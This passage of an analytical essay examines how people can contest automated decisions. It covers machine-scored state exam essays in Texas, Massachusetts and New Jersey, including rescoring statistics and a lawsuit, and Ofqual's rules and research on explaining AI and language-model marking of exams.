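For contestation, the most serious objection is that advice about what to change omits what people cannot change. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation may mention only factors under a person's control, even though the decision may have depended largely on a characteristic such as race. For example, if DUO had told a Dutch vocational student selected for a fraud check only that living further from their parents would have prevented the selection, the student would not have learned that their type of education had also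 raised their score. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to detect bias.

US credit law instead requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four, without omitting any factor that was a principal reason. The stated reasons can be vague. A lender may cite "length of employment", for example, without saying whether it was too long or too short. But they must be the reasons that actually counted against the applicant, even if the applicant can't change them. They are therefore a better starting point for challenging the decision, though less useful to an applicant who wants to know how to improve.

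### What exposes which error

Lena could find the typing error from her recorded marks alone. If the college had recorded them correctly but the software had used last year's weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, her score would have been 64.6 and she would still have missed the place. She could have found that mistake only by recalculating the score with the published weights, because all three recorded marks would have been correct.

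Recalculating the total cannot correct a mark that was badly judged. Suppose an examiner or a scoring engine actually gave the coursework 47, although it deserved 74. The total of 59.1 is then calculated correctly, and Lena needs the coursework, the criteria and someone qualified to mark it again. If she objects to counting the interview, she needs the college's reasons for the rule and evidence of how it affects different applicants. The Houston judge insisted that teachers have a way to test the calculation but left the quality of the measure to the district.

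The kind of review matters too. Wachter and colleagues describe four ways an organisation could respond to a challenge under the GDPR. A person could make a new decision without the algorithm, or make one after considering its result and the objection. A person could also check the data and processing before the algorithm decides again, or the organisation could simply rerun the algorithm with no human involved. Simply rerunning it would give Lena another 59.1. A clerk who compares the entry with her coursework record would solve the problem in a minute, whereas a senior official who reads her whole application but trusts the 47 might reject her again. If a person makes the new decision, it is no longer solely automated, so she loses the GDPR's special safeguards against it.

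### Feeling fairly treated and winning a challenge

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas cites the Supreme Court's view that due process should both make people feel that the government has treated them fairly and reduce mistaken decisions. An explanation can make people feel fairly treated without reducing mistakes. Lena's letter about the exam is polite, specific and easy to understand, and she might well rate it as fair because she does not know about the typing error.

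Suppose the college rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them because of errors, and every justified challenge succeeds. The invented figures below show what might happen with three different letters:

| What the letter contains | Applicants who challenge | Successful challenges | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rejection | 100 | 5 | 10% |
| A counterfactual | 40 | 2 | 4% |
| The recorded marks, the total and the rule | 60 | 40 | 80% |

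The counterfactual reduces complaints by more than half, which the college could easily mistake for an improvement, but it leaves three more errors uncorrected. The success rate of challenges would not reveal this difference, because it is 5% with either of the first two letters. A high success rate can also mislead. If only three of the wrongly rejected applicants complained and all three won, the success rate would be 100%, but 47 errors would remain.

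To measure this properly, researchers would have to give different explanations to people who have received decisions known to be right or wrong, and record who challenges them and who wins. Asking people whether they feel fairly treated cannot replace such an experiment, and neither can asking specialists. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), for example, is an expert focus study of what the GDPR requires of explanations. Experts can judge whether a letter meets the legal standard, but their judgment doesn't show whether an applicant like Lena would notice that 47 should be 74.

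There is a little evidence from Houston about who uses an appeal. The president of the teachers' union identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores between 2012 and 2014. All 12 resigned, retired or accepted another post without going through termination proceedings. Some may have thought the score was right, and others may have wanted to avoid a dismissal on their record. But a teacher who could not test the score had little to gain from a hearing about it, even one with many procedural rights.

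## Machine-scored state exam essays in Texas and Massachusetts

A person can re-mark an essay, so essay marks on the Texas state exam are easier to challenge than the performance scores Houston used against its teachers, which nobody could check. Children take the exam, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), from third grade, at age eight or nine, into high school. Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has marked most of the written answers. School districts have requested tens of thousands of re-marks, and many of the marks have gone up. In Massachusetts, automated scoring went wrong in 2025, and the state learned of the problem after a teacher noticed it.

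### How Texas divides the marking

Texas redesigned its STAAR tests in 2023 to include far more writing. Students wrote about 15.8 million answers in the 2024 tests, and the law gave the Texas Education Agency 21 days to report the results, according to *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), a Fifteenth Court of Appeals judgment on the use of the scoring engine. The agency estimated that marking everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million. The Austin Chronicle reports that the agency needed about 15,000 markers before it introduced the engine and almost 10,000 fewer afterwards.

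Cambium Assessment, which makes the engine, programs it separately for each question, using answers that people have already marked. The engine measures features such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety, as well as features related to meaning. Scoring engines differ in how easily a person can trace a mark back to such features. The Texas safeguards rely on comparing the engine's marks with human ones, so they do not depend on anyone tracing marks in this way.

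The engine marks every answer in English, while people mark all the Spanish ones. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that at least 25% of answers will then go to human markers. The agency's technical study, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, describes which answers people mark. Blank answers, essays of eight words or fewer and essays that mostly copy the question or the reading passage get zero without human review. About a tenth of the other answers go to human markers at random. People also mark unusual answers, such as those with many words new to the engine, and answers the engine scored with low confidence. That spring, people marked about 28% of the 9.7 million answers in reading and writing.

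These markers do not see the engine's mark, so it cannot influence theirs, which replaces it. They know the essay and decide the result, so for the answers they read, they have much of what Sterz and colleagues require. No person considers any of the other answers individually unless someone appeals.

Cambium trains a separate model to predict whether the engine's mark will match a person's, so Williamson's warning that a language model's built-in probabilities are a poor guide to accuracy does not apply directly here. The Texas Education Agency found that the engine performed worse on the low-confidence answers, so the flag is useful. But the cut-off is relative, because it is meant to pick out the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence, however well or badly the engine handles that question.

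The automatic zeros are a weaker point because the random sample leaves these essays out, so it cannot reveal mistaken zeros. In third grade, about 15% of essays, or more than 50,000, got an automatic zero for being too short or copied. Most of these zeros are surely right, since nobody can write an essay in eight words. The rule on copying is riskier because a child who quotes a lot may still have added an idea.

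### What happened when districts asked for new markings

A district that doubts a mark can ask the state for rescoring, and a person then marks the answer again. The state charges $50 unless the mark rises, and it does not allow marks to fall. Dallas has used this right on a large scale. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, those for 2026:

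| District or state, year | Submitted for rescoring | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 | 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, third grade only, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| Texas, 2025 | about 21,600 | 28% |
| Texas, third grade only, 2025 | not reported | about 70% |
| Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | 21% |

In 2025, nearly 6,200 results changed statewide, out of more than 3 million reading tests, and the state was still reviewing some requests at the time. In 2026, more than 13,300 results rose.

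The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, said the results affected trust in the system: "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern." A state official replied to another district that people had scored some of the answers in question and the discrepancies reflected the "inherent variability in evaluating writing".

The 2026 figures support the official on this point. Of the marks that rose, 58% came from the engine and 42% from people. If people marked about 28% of all answers, as in 2024, a human mark was almost twice as likely to be raised as an engine mark. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rescoring mainly corrects the engine. It does not show that the engine is the better marker, however, because people get the unusual and borderline answers, on which a second marker is more likely to disagree.

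### Why 35% is not an error rate

Districts choose which tests to submit for rescoring. In Arlington, near Dallas, teachers and administrators looked for tests whose scores did not match the students' classroom performance, according to Audacy's *Arlington ISD plans appeal of STAAR test results*. Choosing well increases the share of submitted tests whose scores rise, but that share is weak evidence about the tests districts did not submit.

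Markers also disagree with each other, and the state changes a mark only when the second marker's is higher. Suppose a second, equally good marker would mark 150 of 1,000 essays higher, 150 lower and 700 the same. A district submits 200 essays that look undermarked, and because its teachers judge well, 70 of them are among the 150 that the second marker would raise. The success rate is 35%, the same as in Dallas, even though the first marks were right on average. If the district had submitted all 1,000 essays, 15% would have risen and none would have fallen.

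Human markers in Texas often disagree. In spring 2024, two people gave a third-grade essay the same mark for ideas, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 68% of cases. The scoring engine contains two models, each of which imitates one of the two markers. The models' marks matched those markers' marks in 70% and 74% of cases.

State officials emphasise that the tests whose scores were raised are a "sliver" of the total, and 6,200 out of 3 million is 0.2%. This figure cannot be an error rate either, because nobody re-marked the millions of tests that districts did not submit.

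Measuring whether the engine is too harsh would require drawing answers at random, having people mark them without seeing the engine's mark or knowing whether anyone has complained, and counting the marks that fall as well as those that rise. Texas comes close to this by sending a random tenth of answers to human markers. The averages in the 2024 study imply that the engine's mean essay mark was between 0.1 points lower and 0.2 points higher than the human mean, depending on the grade, on a ten-point scale. In the same year, 43% of the marks that Dallas challenged went up. A high success rate for challenges can therefore occur even when the engine is about as generous as human markers.

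Individual scores can be wrong even when the averages match. In about 7% of third-grade essays, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human markers' score by two or more points out of six. Cambium evaluated its own engine, under the agency's direction, and the comparison covered only one spring and left out the automatic zeros.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain away. If the engine and people disagreed about as often as in 2024, and equally often in both directions, about a fifth of randomly chosen third-grade essays would get a higher mark for ideas. Choosing essays carefully could raise that share to 35%, but 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted statewide received higher marks. In nearly 40% of the Dallas cases, the mark rose by four points or more. Either teachers were exceptionally good at spotting third-grade essays that had been marked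 too low, or the original marks in that grade were often too low.

The mark scheme may partly explain the size of the jumps. Two markers each award up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions such as spelling, and the state adds their marks together. An essay that gets nothing for ideas also gets nothing for conventions, so if the engine gives 0 for ideas, the total is 0. If two people then each give one point for ideas, they can also each give up to two for conventions, and this one-point disagreement with the engine about ideas can raise the total from 0 to 6.

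*TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* (Cave, 2026), written for a Texas educators' association, reports that about half of all third-graders got zero for their essay in 2026 and none got nine or ten points. Cave suspects that the task or the mark scheme is too hard for the age group, which would be a problem even if people marked every essay. A blind re-marking of a few thousand third-grade essays, including the automatic zeros, could distinguish that problem from a fault in the scoring engine.

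### The districts' lawsuit

Texas gives every school and district a grade from A to F, based largely on STAAR results. A school that fails five years in a row can trigger a state takeover of its district. In August 2024, five districts sued to stop the state from publishing that year's grades, and 28 more joined them. A local court blocked publication.

The law requires an independent body to find the exam valid and reliable. The districts argued that the state's panel of testing experts was not independent because it also advised on developing the exam. They also argued that the engine was unreliable, citing results they could not explain, such as a drop of eight percentage points in fifth-grade science, their success with rescoring, and an early study in which the engine had been "not successful". The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that they also blamed the new grading for low reading scores.

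The Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the case in July 2025. The state's education commissioner is immune from such suits unless he exceeds his legal authority. Texas law does not specify whether people or machines must mark the exam. It requires the expert panel to judge whether the exam is valid and reliable, and the panel had done so. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the engine marks well, which it called "an important and highly technical issue".

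The court nevertheless found the districts' evidence worthless without an expert to interpret it. Two members of the panel had testified for the state, and the districts had brought no testing expert of their own. The fifth-graders who did badly in science had been in first grade when schools closed in 2020, which was another possible cause of their low scores. The unsuccessful study was an early field test, and the engine later improved and met the criteria for every question. The court also held that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agree, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

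The court's point is true of a single essay with two marks, but less true of the system as a whole. A senior marker can settle which of two marks is better, as already happens in Texas when two human markers are far apart on an essay. And if the engine's marks were consistently lower than people's in a random sample, that would show the engine is harsher, even if nobody could settle every individual case. The court's point was a good reason to discount the districts' figures and to collect better ones.

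A dissenting judge would have let the districts seek data from the state before the court ruled on that part of the case. The majority objected that the districts had asked for far too much, in effect a search through millions of results. The districts needed an expert, who would have needed data that only the state and its contractors held. But the state had already published a technical report on the engine, and the districts could have hired someone to critique it.

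### Who can afford a second opinion

Parents cannot apply to the state directly. The district submits the request, and the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events* instructs it to include a purchase order number, since it will receive the bill. If p is the share of marks that rise, a district pays on average

50 × (1 − p) ÷ p

dollars for each one. That is about $93 at the Dallas rate of 35% and about $190 at the statewide rate for 2026. Dallas would have paid around $176,000 for its unsuccessful requests in 2025. Arlington spent more than $200,000, according to The Dallas Express. A district with less money, or without staff to pick out promising essays, gets fewer corrections even if the engine makes just as many mistakes there.

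Small districts can still have tests rescored. Alpine, with about 900 students, submitted 79, and 37% of them received higher scores. Its superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, wondered how many families had received a wrong result in the past "as if it were definitive and accurate".

At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, the district submitted 59 tests. Twenty-two came back with higher scores, and seven students went from failing their English exam to passing it. One could stay in a class period reserved for the basketball team, and another had room for an advanced course. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents at his school, where most students come from low-income families, would have risked $50 themselves.

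A district's interests in rescoring only partly overlap with its students'. A district has most to gain when a new mark might improve a school's rating, and five Dallas schools did get better ratings after rescoring, according to The Texas Tribune's *House Democrats’ frustration with STAAR bill highlights divide* (2025). The district has less reason to pay for rescoring when a student's mark is unlikely to affect the rating, however much the mark matters to the student.

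The rule that marks cannot fall on appeal removes a risk that would deter students with a good case. But it also means that ordinary disagreement between markers can only help those who appeal. In the example of the 1,000 essays, a school in a district that appeals gains points on 70 of them and loses none, while an equally good school in a district that does not appeal gains nothing, even though the state compares the two.

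Texas's 2025 school ratings, published in August, did not include the 4,370 tests that the Arlington school district had asked the state to review. In December, the state raised the scores of 38 of the district's schools, some by a whole letter grade, The Austin Chronicle reports.

### Automatic rescoring since December 2025

Since the December 2025 exams, Texas has automatically rescored some essays when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). House Bill 8, a 2025 state law, makes this rescoring mandatory and free of charge. The requirement takes effect in the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

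With this, the decision no longer depends on the district's budget or the parents' confidence, at least for students near a boundary. It also directs human effort to the essays where a single point has the greatest effect. But the state does not re-mark the essays of students just above a boundary, so more students will pass than if it checked both sides. That is defensible if wrongly failing a student does more harm than wrongly passing one, although a student who passes by mistake may miss extra teaching.

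The rule also misses some of the worst errors. If an essay deserves 6 points and gets 0, the student may end up five points below the boundary, where nobody checks the score again unless the district asks. This may be one reason districts still sent three times as many requests in spring 2026 as the year before.

A new exam will replace STAAR in 2027–28. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that both kinds of rescoring will continue. Districts will still pay for requests that do not raise a score.

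A separate correction in September 2026 gave about 27,200 students extra credit for very short typed answers, such as a number or a single word, The Texas Tribune reports. It did not involve the engine's marks. Subject experts review these short answers every year for cases that the original rules did not foresee. They might, for example, accept "ferst" where the correct answer is "first". The extra credit improved the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The review helped twice as many students as that spring's appeals did, and no one had to notice a mistake or pay a fee.

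### The Massachusetts error that a teacher noticed

Massachusetts uses an automated engine to mark essays in its state exam, the MCAS (Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System). In the summer of 2025, about 1,400 of 750,000 essays were found to have the wrong score. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a Lowell elementary school teacher compared her students' essays with their scores in July and found that some did not match. An administrator marked three of them again. One score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third went from 0 to 6 out of 7.

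The state gives districts preliminary results so that they can report such problems. After Lowell reported one, the testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. The state considered the problem solved by early August and attributed it to a temporary technical issue. It also said that one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts average almost ten per district.

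The state had a safeguard that could have caught the fault. For grades 3 to 8, Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes a read-behind, in which people score 10% of the essays again. If that rate applied to all 750,000 essays, people would have read 75,000, including about 140 of those affected by the fault.

But 140 essays are easy to overlook among 75,000. If people and the engine normally disagree by at least a point on 30% of essays, roughly as in Texas, the sample would contain about 22,500 disagreements without any fault. By chance alone, that number varies by about 125 from one sample to the next (the square root of 75,000 × 0.3 × 0.7). A fault that adds at most 140 disagreements would raise the rate only from 30% to 30.2%.

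Searching the sample for large gaps between the engine's scores and a person's would have given a different result. Very few essays should get 0 from the engine and 6 from a person, so even a dozen such cases would be a reason to stop and investigate. Comparing the marks batch by batch would also help. If the fault had affected 1,400 of the 2,000 essays that the engine marked on one afternoon, 70% of the sample from that afternoon would have been wrong. Analyzing the existing sample better would have helped much more than enlarging it. The search for large gaps would still miss many small errors, like the one- and two-point errors in Lowell.

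Unlike the statisticians, the teacher had her students' essays and scores side by side, so she could see that something was wrong without knowing how the engine works. Rescoring in Texas corrects one answer at a time, but her complaint about a few essays in Massachusetts led the contractor to the other 1,400. The EDPS recommends using appeals in this way, and the third-grade results in Texas would be an obvious place to try it.

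In grade 10, the engine and a person each score every MCAS essay. If the engine gives an essay 0 and the person gives it 6, the discrepancy appears in that student's own record. A grade 5 essay has only a one-in-ten chance of also being scored by a person. Giving the younger grades the same protection would require people to read the other 90% of their essays, which would use up much of what the engine saves.

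### New Jersey's choice in 2026

New Jersey introduced new state tests in spring 2026 and chose the Texas model, with Cambium's engine. People mark answers that the system flags as unusual or borderline, and Cambium expected them to mark about 25% of the total, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. An engine alone had scored about 90% of the essays the year before, so the new system gives people more to do. Around 2016, New Jersey had a person and an engine mark every piece of writing, and a second person read it if their scores were far apart.

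The president of the state's largest teachers' union, Steve Beatty, wants a person to reassess the writing of every student who fails the machine-scored sections. This would cost more than re-marking only the essays of students who are a point short, as Texas does, but it would also include the child whose essay got 0 instead of 6.

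## England's exam regulator on which marking systems can be explained

An exam board in England could not copy the Texas system, in which software alone marks most of the answers. Ofqual told all exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules (Ofqual, 2024). Examiners still mark all written exams, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

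### Why the marker must be a person

Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* quotes a condition requiring exam boards to use marking criteria that are "understood by Assessors". Ofqual's *Section J* defines an assessor as a person who marks work, or reviews the marking, by using criteria to make judgements. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from one of the boards, concludes that software falls outside this definition. Ofqual's rules let "person" include organisations unless the context suggests otherwise, so a company might argue that it is the assessor and the software is only its tool. But someone must still understand the criteria and make the judgement, and in Williamson's view no current AI exercises academic judgement.

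Ofqual's second reason was precaution, because AI marking might be biased or inaccurate, and people might not be able to see how it arrived at a mark. Better evidence could remove this objection, but Ofqual would still have to change its definition, which requires a human marker, before an accurate and well-understood system could mark alone.

The rule does not cover automatic marking systems that only follow rules set by human experts, because Ofqual does not count them as AI. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, experts use their judgement to write the questions and the answer key, and marking the answers requires no further judgement.

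It is less clear how much a person must do before AI stops being the "sole" marker. An examiner who glances at each AI mark and confirms it might satisfy the wording, although, according to the working paper, seeing the mark can bias reviewers towards it. Ofqual prefers AI to check human markers. Tes (2024) reported that AQA, England's largest exam board, planned to test how well AI marks matched those of senior markers, so that it could find examiners whose marking was inaccurate. An AI error in this role may waste a senior marker's time, but it need not change a student's grade.

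### Four kinds of marking system

Williamson's working paper, which Ofqual published in January 2026, compares four kinds of machine-learning system for marking. A feature-based engine measures qualities that its developers have chosen, such as range of vocabulary, and combines them in a formula fitted to examiners' marks. A neural network trained on marked answers learns what to measure and passes the results through many layers of calculation. A fine-tuned language model is trained first on a huge amount of general text and then on marked answers. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that gets no further training on marked answers. The exam board gives it the mark scheme and the student's answer and asks for a mark.

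| System | Can an expert trace how it produced a mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Does the developer of the marking system control the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned language model | No | Not necessarily | Only the marked answers |
| Prompted language model | No | Not necessarily | No |

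A marking system can be repeatable without being transparent. The neural network gives an answer the same mark every time, but even its designers cannot follow how it combines what it measures. Language models may not even be repeatable. Their outputs are partly random, and although developers can reduce the randomness through a setting called temperature, Williamson cites research in which outputs varied even with this setting at zero. The problem may be smaller with newer models. In pilot tests reported in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), changing the temperature did not affect the marks. However, the company that owns a model can update it without notice, so an exam board may end up marking with a different model from the one it tested.

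Controlling the training data matters mainly because it lets an exam board look for bias. An engine trained only on marked answers can pick up the examiners' prejudices, but the board can check those answers for signs of bias. A prompted language model does not learn from the examiners' marks, but it may carry biases from its general training text, which the board usually cannot inspect. A language model fine-tuned on marked answers can pick up biases from both sources.

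The feature-based engine looks best in the table, but it is hard to use in England's exams. The boards write new questions for every exam and almost never try them out beforehand, so there are no marked answers to train the engine on. Examiners would have to mark a large sample after the exam, within the few weeks available for all the marking. A prompted language model is appealing largely because it needs only the mark scheme.

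An exam board may not have to give up accuracy to get a system it can explain. Williamson cites researchers who call this trade-off a myth, and notes that opaque scoring does not always outperform other automated systems.

### One short answer, marked by two systems

Suppose a science exam asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. Students get one mark for stating that metal conducts heat better and another for stating that heat therefore leaves the hand faster. One student writes, "Metal pulls the warmth out of your hand quicker." An examiner would give this 1 mark out of 2, because the student says that heat leaves the hand faster but doesn't mention conduction.

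A very simple feature-based engine might use this formula:

Mark = 0.1 + 0.9C + 0.8H + 0.02W

C is 1 if the answer contains a form of the word "conduct" and 0 if it doesn't. H is 1 if the answer contains both "heat" and "faster". W is the number of words. The engine rounds the result to a whole mark, up to a maximum of 2. The student's nine words contain neither "conduct" nor "heat", so the result is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, and the student gets 0.

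The mark is wrong, but anyone who has the formula can find out why. If the student had written "heat" and "faster" instead of "warmth" and "quicker", the result would have been 1.08 and the mark 1. The board can add the missing synonyms and re-mark every answer. The formula also reveals another fault, which is that the engine rewards students for writing more. Twenty words of padding would have raised the result to 0.68, which rounds up to 1. Real engines can have well over a thousand features, and a mark can then be traced in the same way, but only by a specialist.

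Now suppose the board gives the question, the mark scheme and the answer to a prompted language model, which outputs 1. This is the right mark, and such models are generally much better than a list of keywords at handling different wordings. But the board has no formula to inspect. It can't tell from the mark whether the model treated "warmth" as meaning "heat", or whether another student would get the mark for the same idea in different words. Ofqual requires boards to take into account all admissible evidence in an answer. Williamson points out that, without further tests, a board could not know whether an opaque system had ignored the second half of a student's answer.

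The student is better off with the language model in this case. But the board is also responsible for the other 100,000 students, so it needs a way to know when the model will make mistakes.

### What agreement with examiners can show

Developers usually defend a marking system by showing how closely its marks agree with examiners' marks. A common measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the gaps between two sets of marks with the gaps one would expect from pairing the same marks at random. It squares each gap, so one error of two marks counts as much as four errors of one mark:

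QWK = 1 − average squared gap ÷ average squared gap with random pairing

A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose an examiner gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 marks. Engine A gives them 2, 2, 3 and 4, and engine B gives them 1, 2, 3 and 2. Both engines match the examiner on three of the four answers. If each engine's marks were paired with the examiner's at random, the average squared gap would be 2 for either engine. The actual average is 0.25 for engine A, which gives a QWK of 0.875, and 1 for engine B, which gives 0.5. Unlike the percentage of matching marks, QWK therefore distinguishes small errors from large ones.

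But it does not show what either engine gives marks for. Suppose the four answers are 50, 100, 150 and 200 words long. A third engine that gives one mark for every 50 words would have a perfect QWK of 1 without measuring anything the exam is supposed to test. Length and marks never match this exactly in real exams, but students who know more tend to write longer answers. Once students learned that this engine rewards length, they would pad their answers, and the agreement would fall sharply.

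For this reason, the guidance that Williamson reviews treats agreement with examiners as necessary but not sufficient evidence. Agreement supports only the claim that a system predicts the marks examiners would give. A board that wants to claim more, such as that the system marks better than examiners, must also investigate which qualities of an answer affect the mark, for instance by altering answers. Lottridge and colleagues, in 2023 work that Williamson cites, found that engines built on BERT, an early language model from Google, were more likely than a feature-based engine to give undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words or on the wrong topic.

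High average agreement can also hide unfairness between groups. In a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang, GPT-4o marked essays without having seen any examples, and the gap between its marks and human marks varied with the writer's race or ethnicity. The model predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's score. The researchers could not determine which aspects of the essays were responsible.

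Much of the research in the working paper used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, and the findings were mixed. Henkel and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 matched expert markers on short reading-comprehension answers, but Casabianca and colleagues considered the evidence too weak to use GPT-4's marks alone for a high-stakes writing test.

Yeadon and colleagues, physicists at Durham University, tested five later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. One test used 1,151 questions from GCSE and A-level physics papers and from textbooks. An older AI model had written the answers, so real students' work might be harder to mark. When the models had the correct solutions, their combined marks differed from the human reference by an average of 8.3% of the available marks, and the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement,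 was 0.90.

The researchers then gave the models false solutions, for example with a number ten times too large. The average error rose to 31.6%. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to answers that the human markers had considered fully correct. The models had evidently been comparing the answers with the solution far more than checking the physics. The high agreement in the first test had concealed this because those solutions were correct. QWK also understated the problem, falling only to 0.76 while the average error almost quadrupled. The human markers did not get false solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of them would have noticed the errors.

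The models could also be too rigid. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The textbook's answer was 9.4 yards, but when the models marked without seeing it, all five gave zero to the more precise answer of 9.361. When the models had correct solutions, the number of answers that got full marks from the human markers but zero from all five models rose from nine to 12.

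In another test, the models marked 55 scripts, each with five short physics essays. Without examples, the models' combined marks were off by an average of 13.4 points out of 100. When the researchers gave them five example scripts with marks, the average error fell to 3.2, whereas two human markers typically differed by 6.8. But the models' ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the humans' ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and about 0 for an unrelated one, was 0.03. The models had apparently learned from the examples what marks were usual. Giving every script 65 would probably have produced a similar average error.

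The human markers hardly agreed on the order of the essays either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. It is therefore impossible to tell from these marks whether the models ranked the essays badly. An exam board also could not use marks like these to show that any system, human or AI, rewards good essays.

### Three ways to explain a mark afterwards

In *Ofqual boss* (Bauckham, 2026), an article for Tes, England's chief regulator argues that students must be able to challenge their marks, and that this becomes much harder when AI produces them. Bauckham also told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*. Three kinds of post-hoc explanation might answer that question.

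A word-importance map highlights the words that most affected the mark. One way to make one is to remove each word in turn and have the system mark the answer again. If removing "warmth" from the answer about the spoon lowers the mark from 1 to 0, the word evidently mattered. These maps help to find faults, such as an engine whose marks depend heavily on a dialect word, but they are less useful to a student because they don't explain how the system interpreted the word or which criterion the answer failed to meet. Much of an essay's quality lies in how its sentences connect, which a map of single words can hardly show. Lottridge and colleagues concluded in 2024 that these methods could not yet explain AI marks satisfactorily.

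Another approach is to explain the mark using a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Suppose a simple formula gives the same mark as a neural network on 95 answers out of 100. Its explanation is wrong for the other five, because it explains a mark the student did not get. It can also be wrong for the 95, because two models can arrive at the same mark in different ways, as the word-counting engine and the examiner did. Williamson warns that such explanations can mislead people about what caused a mark.

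A language model can also write its own rationale, which is the easiest explanation to obtain and to read. In a 2023 study of marking by GPT-4, Naismith and colleagues cautioned that the model's rationales might not reflect how it had assigned the marks, and might rationalise marks that resulted from a bias. Yeadon and colleagues had their newer models return only a number, so their results don't show whether those models' rationales would have the same problems.

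A board could test its own model's rationales by changing the answers. It might take 200 essays, add spelling mistakes that should not affect the mark, and have the model mark both versions. If the marks fell on 60 essays but only 15 of their rationales mentioned spelling, the other 45 would have left out a probable cause of the lower mark. The board would also need to have the model mark some unchanged essays twice, because a few marks may fall by chance.

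A rationale that fails this test can still help a student dispute a mark, because an examiner can check its criticisms against the essay. But a board that uses it to look for faults in the marking system may correct the wrong thing and leave the spelling bias in place.

### Four possible responses

The working paper sets out four ways in which exam boards and regulators could deal with systems they cannot fully explain.

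They could avoid such systems or limit what the systems do. In one hybrid design, called a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first detects ideas that people understand, and a simple formula then turns these into a mark. For the spoon question, the network would detect whether the student mentions conduction and whether heat leaves the hand faster, and each would earn one mark. An examiner could see that the student lost a mark for not mentioning conduction, and could correct the system if the student had mentioned it. It would still be unclear how the network detected the ideas. This design suits questions that award marks for separate points much better than essays, whose qualities are harder to list.

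A second response is to accept less explanation. Ferrara and Qunbar proposed in 2022 that marks should count as valid if "significant portions" of a system's features are explainable and relevant to what the exam tests, and the marks are at least as accurate as human ones. But a significant portion is hard to define. Even if 90 of an engine's 100 features are explainable, the other ten might account for most of the differences between students' marks. Williamson therefore suggests measuring how much of the variation in marks the explainable features account for. Researchers have not yet agreed how to measure this or how much would be enough.

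Boards could also investigate a system's marks with methods such as word-importance maps. Of these first three responses, only this one works for a prompted language model, which has no chosen features to inspect. However, these methods are still unreliable, and a board can use them only after the system has marked some answers.

The last idea is to redesign exams and marking together. Experts would decide what a good performance looks like, then write tasks that let students show it and choose in advance what the engine should measure. The spoon question could become two questions, one about which material conducts heat better and one about how this affects the heat in your hand. Both would be easy to mark, and the marks would be easy to explain. But the new questions would reveal that conduction is the answer, so they would no longer test whether students can connect the two ideas by themselves.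 The paper lists narrowing what exams measure in this way among the risks of AI marking.

None of the four yet works well for long essays. For short factual answers, limiting the neural network to detecting ideas seems the most promising, because a student can dispute a missing idea by pointing to the sentence that expresses it. Besides an explanation, students need a way to contest their grades, which Ofqual's 2020 grading formula did not give them even though it was fully interpretable.

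### The dispute over a double standard

Examiners cannot fully explain their marks either. In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics therefore hold AI to an "unrealistically high standard". Williamson reports their view that neural networks are opaque but not substantially more so than people, and that in some respects the networks already meet the human standard of transparency.

Maclure replied in 2021 that this argument compares AI with an isolated human mind, whereas important decisions come from institutions designed to compensate for individuals' weaknesses. Maclure's example is the courts, where a judge may be biased but the legal process exists partly to neutralise that bias. Exam boards likewise train examiners, have them practise on the same scripts and monitor their marks. These precautions are needed because the human mind is limited, and that limitation does not justify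 being lenient with AI.

Adams made a different objection in 2023, arguing that people share social norms that make human decisions intelligible even when the person who made them can't explain them well. A teacher who knows the mark scheme and how examiners work can often guess why an essay got a low mark. No such background helps with a language model, which may react to a change that no reader would notice. Adams also sees no reason to prefer a decision-maker's explanation to one we find ourselves. If that is right, human and machine decisions are not equally opaque just because neither people nor machines explain them well.

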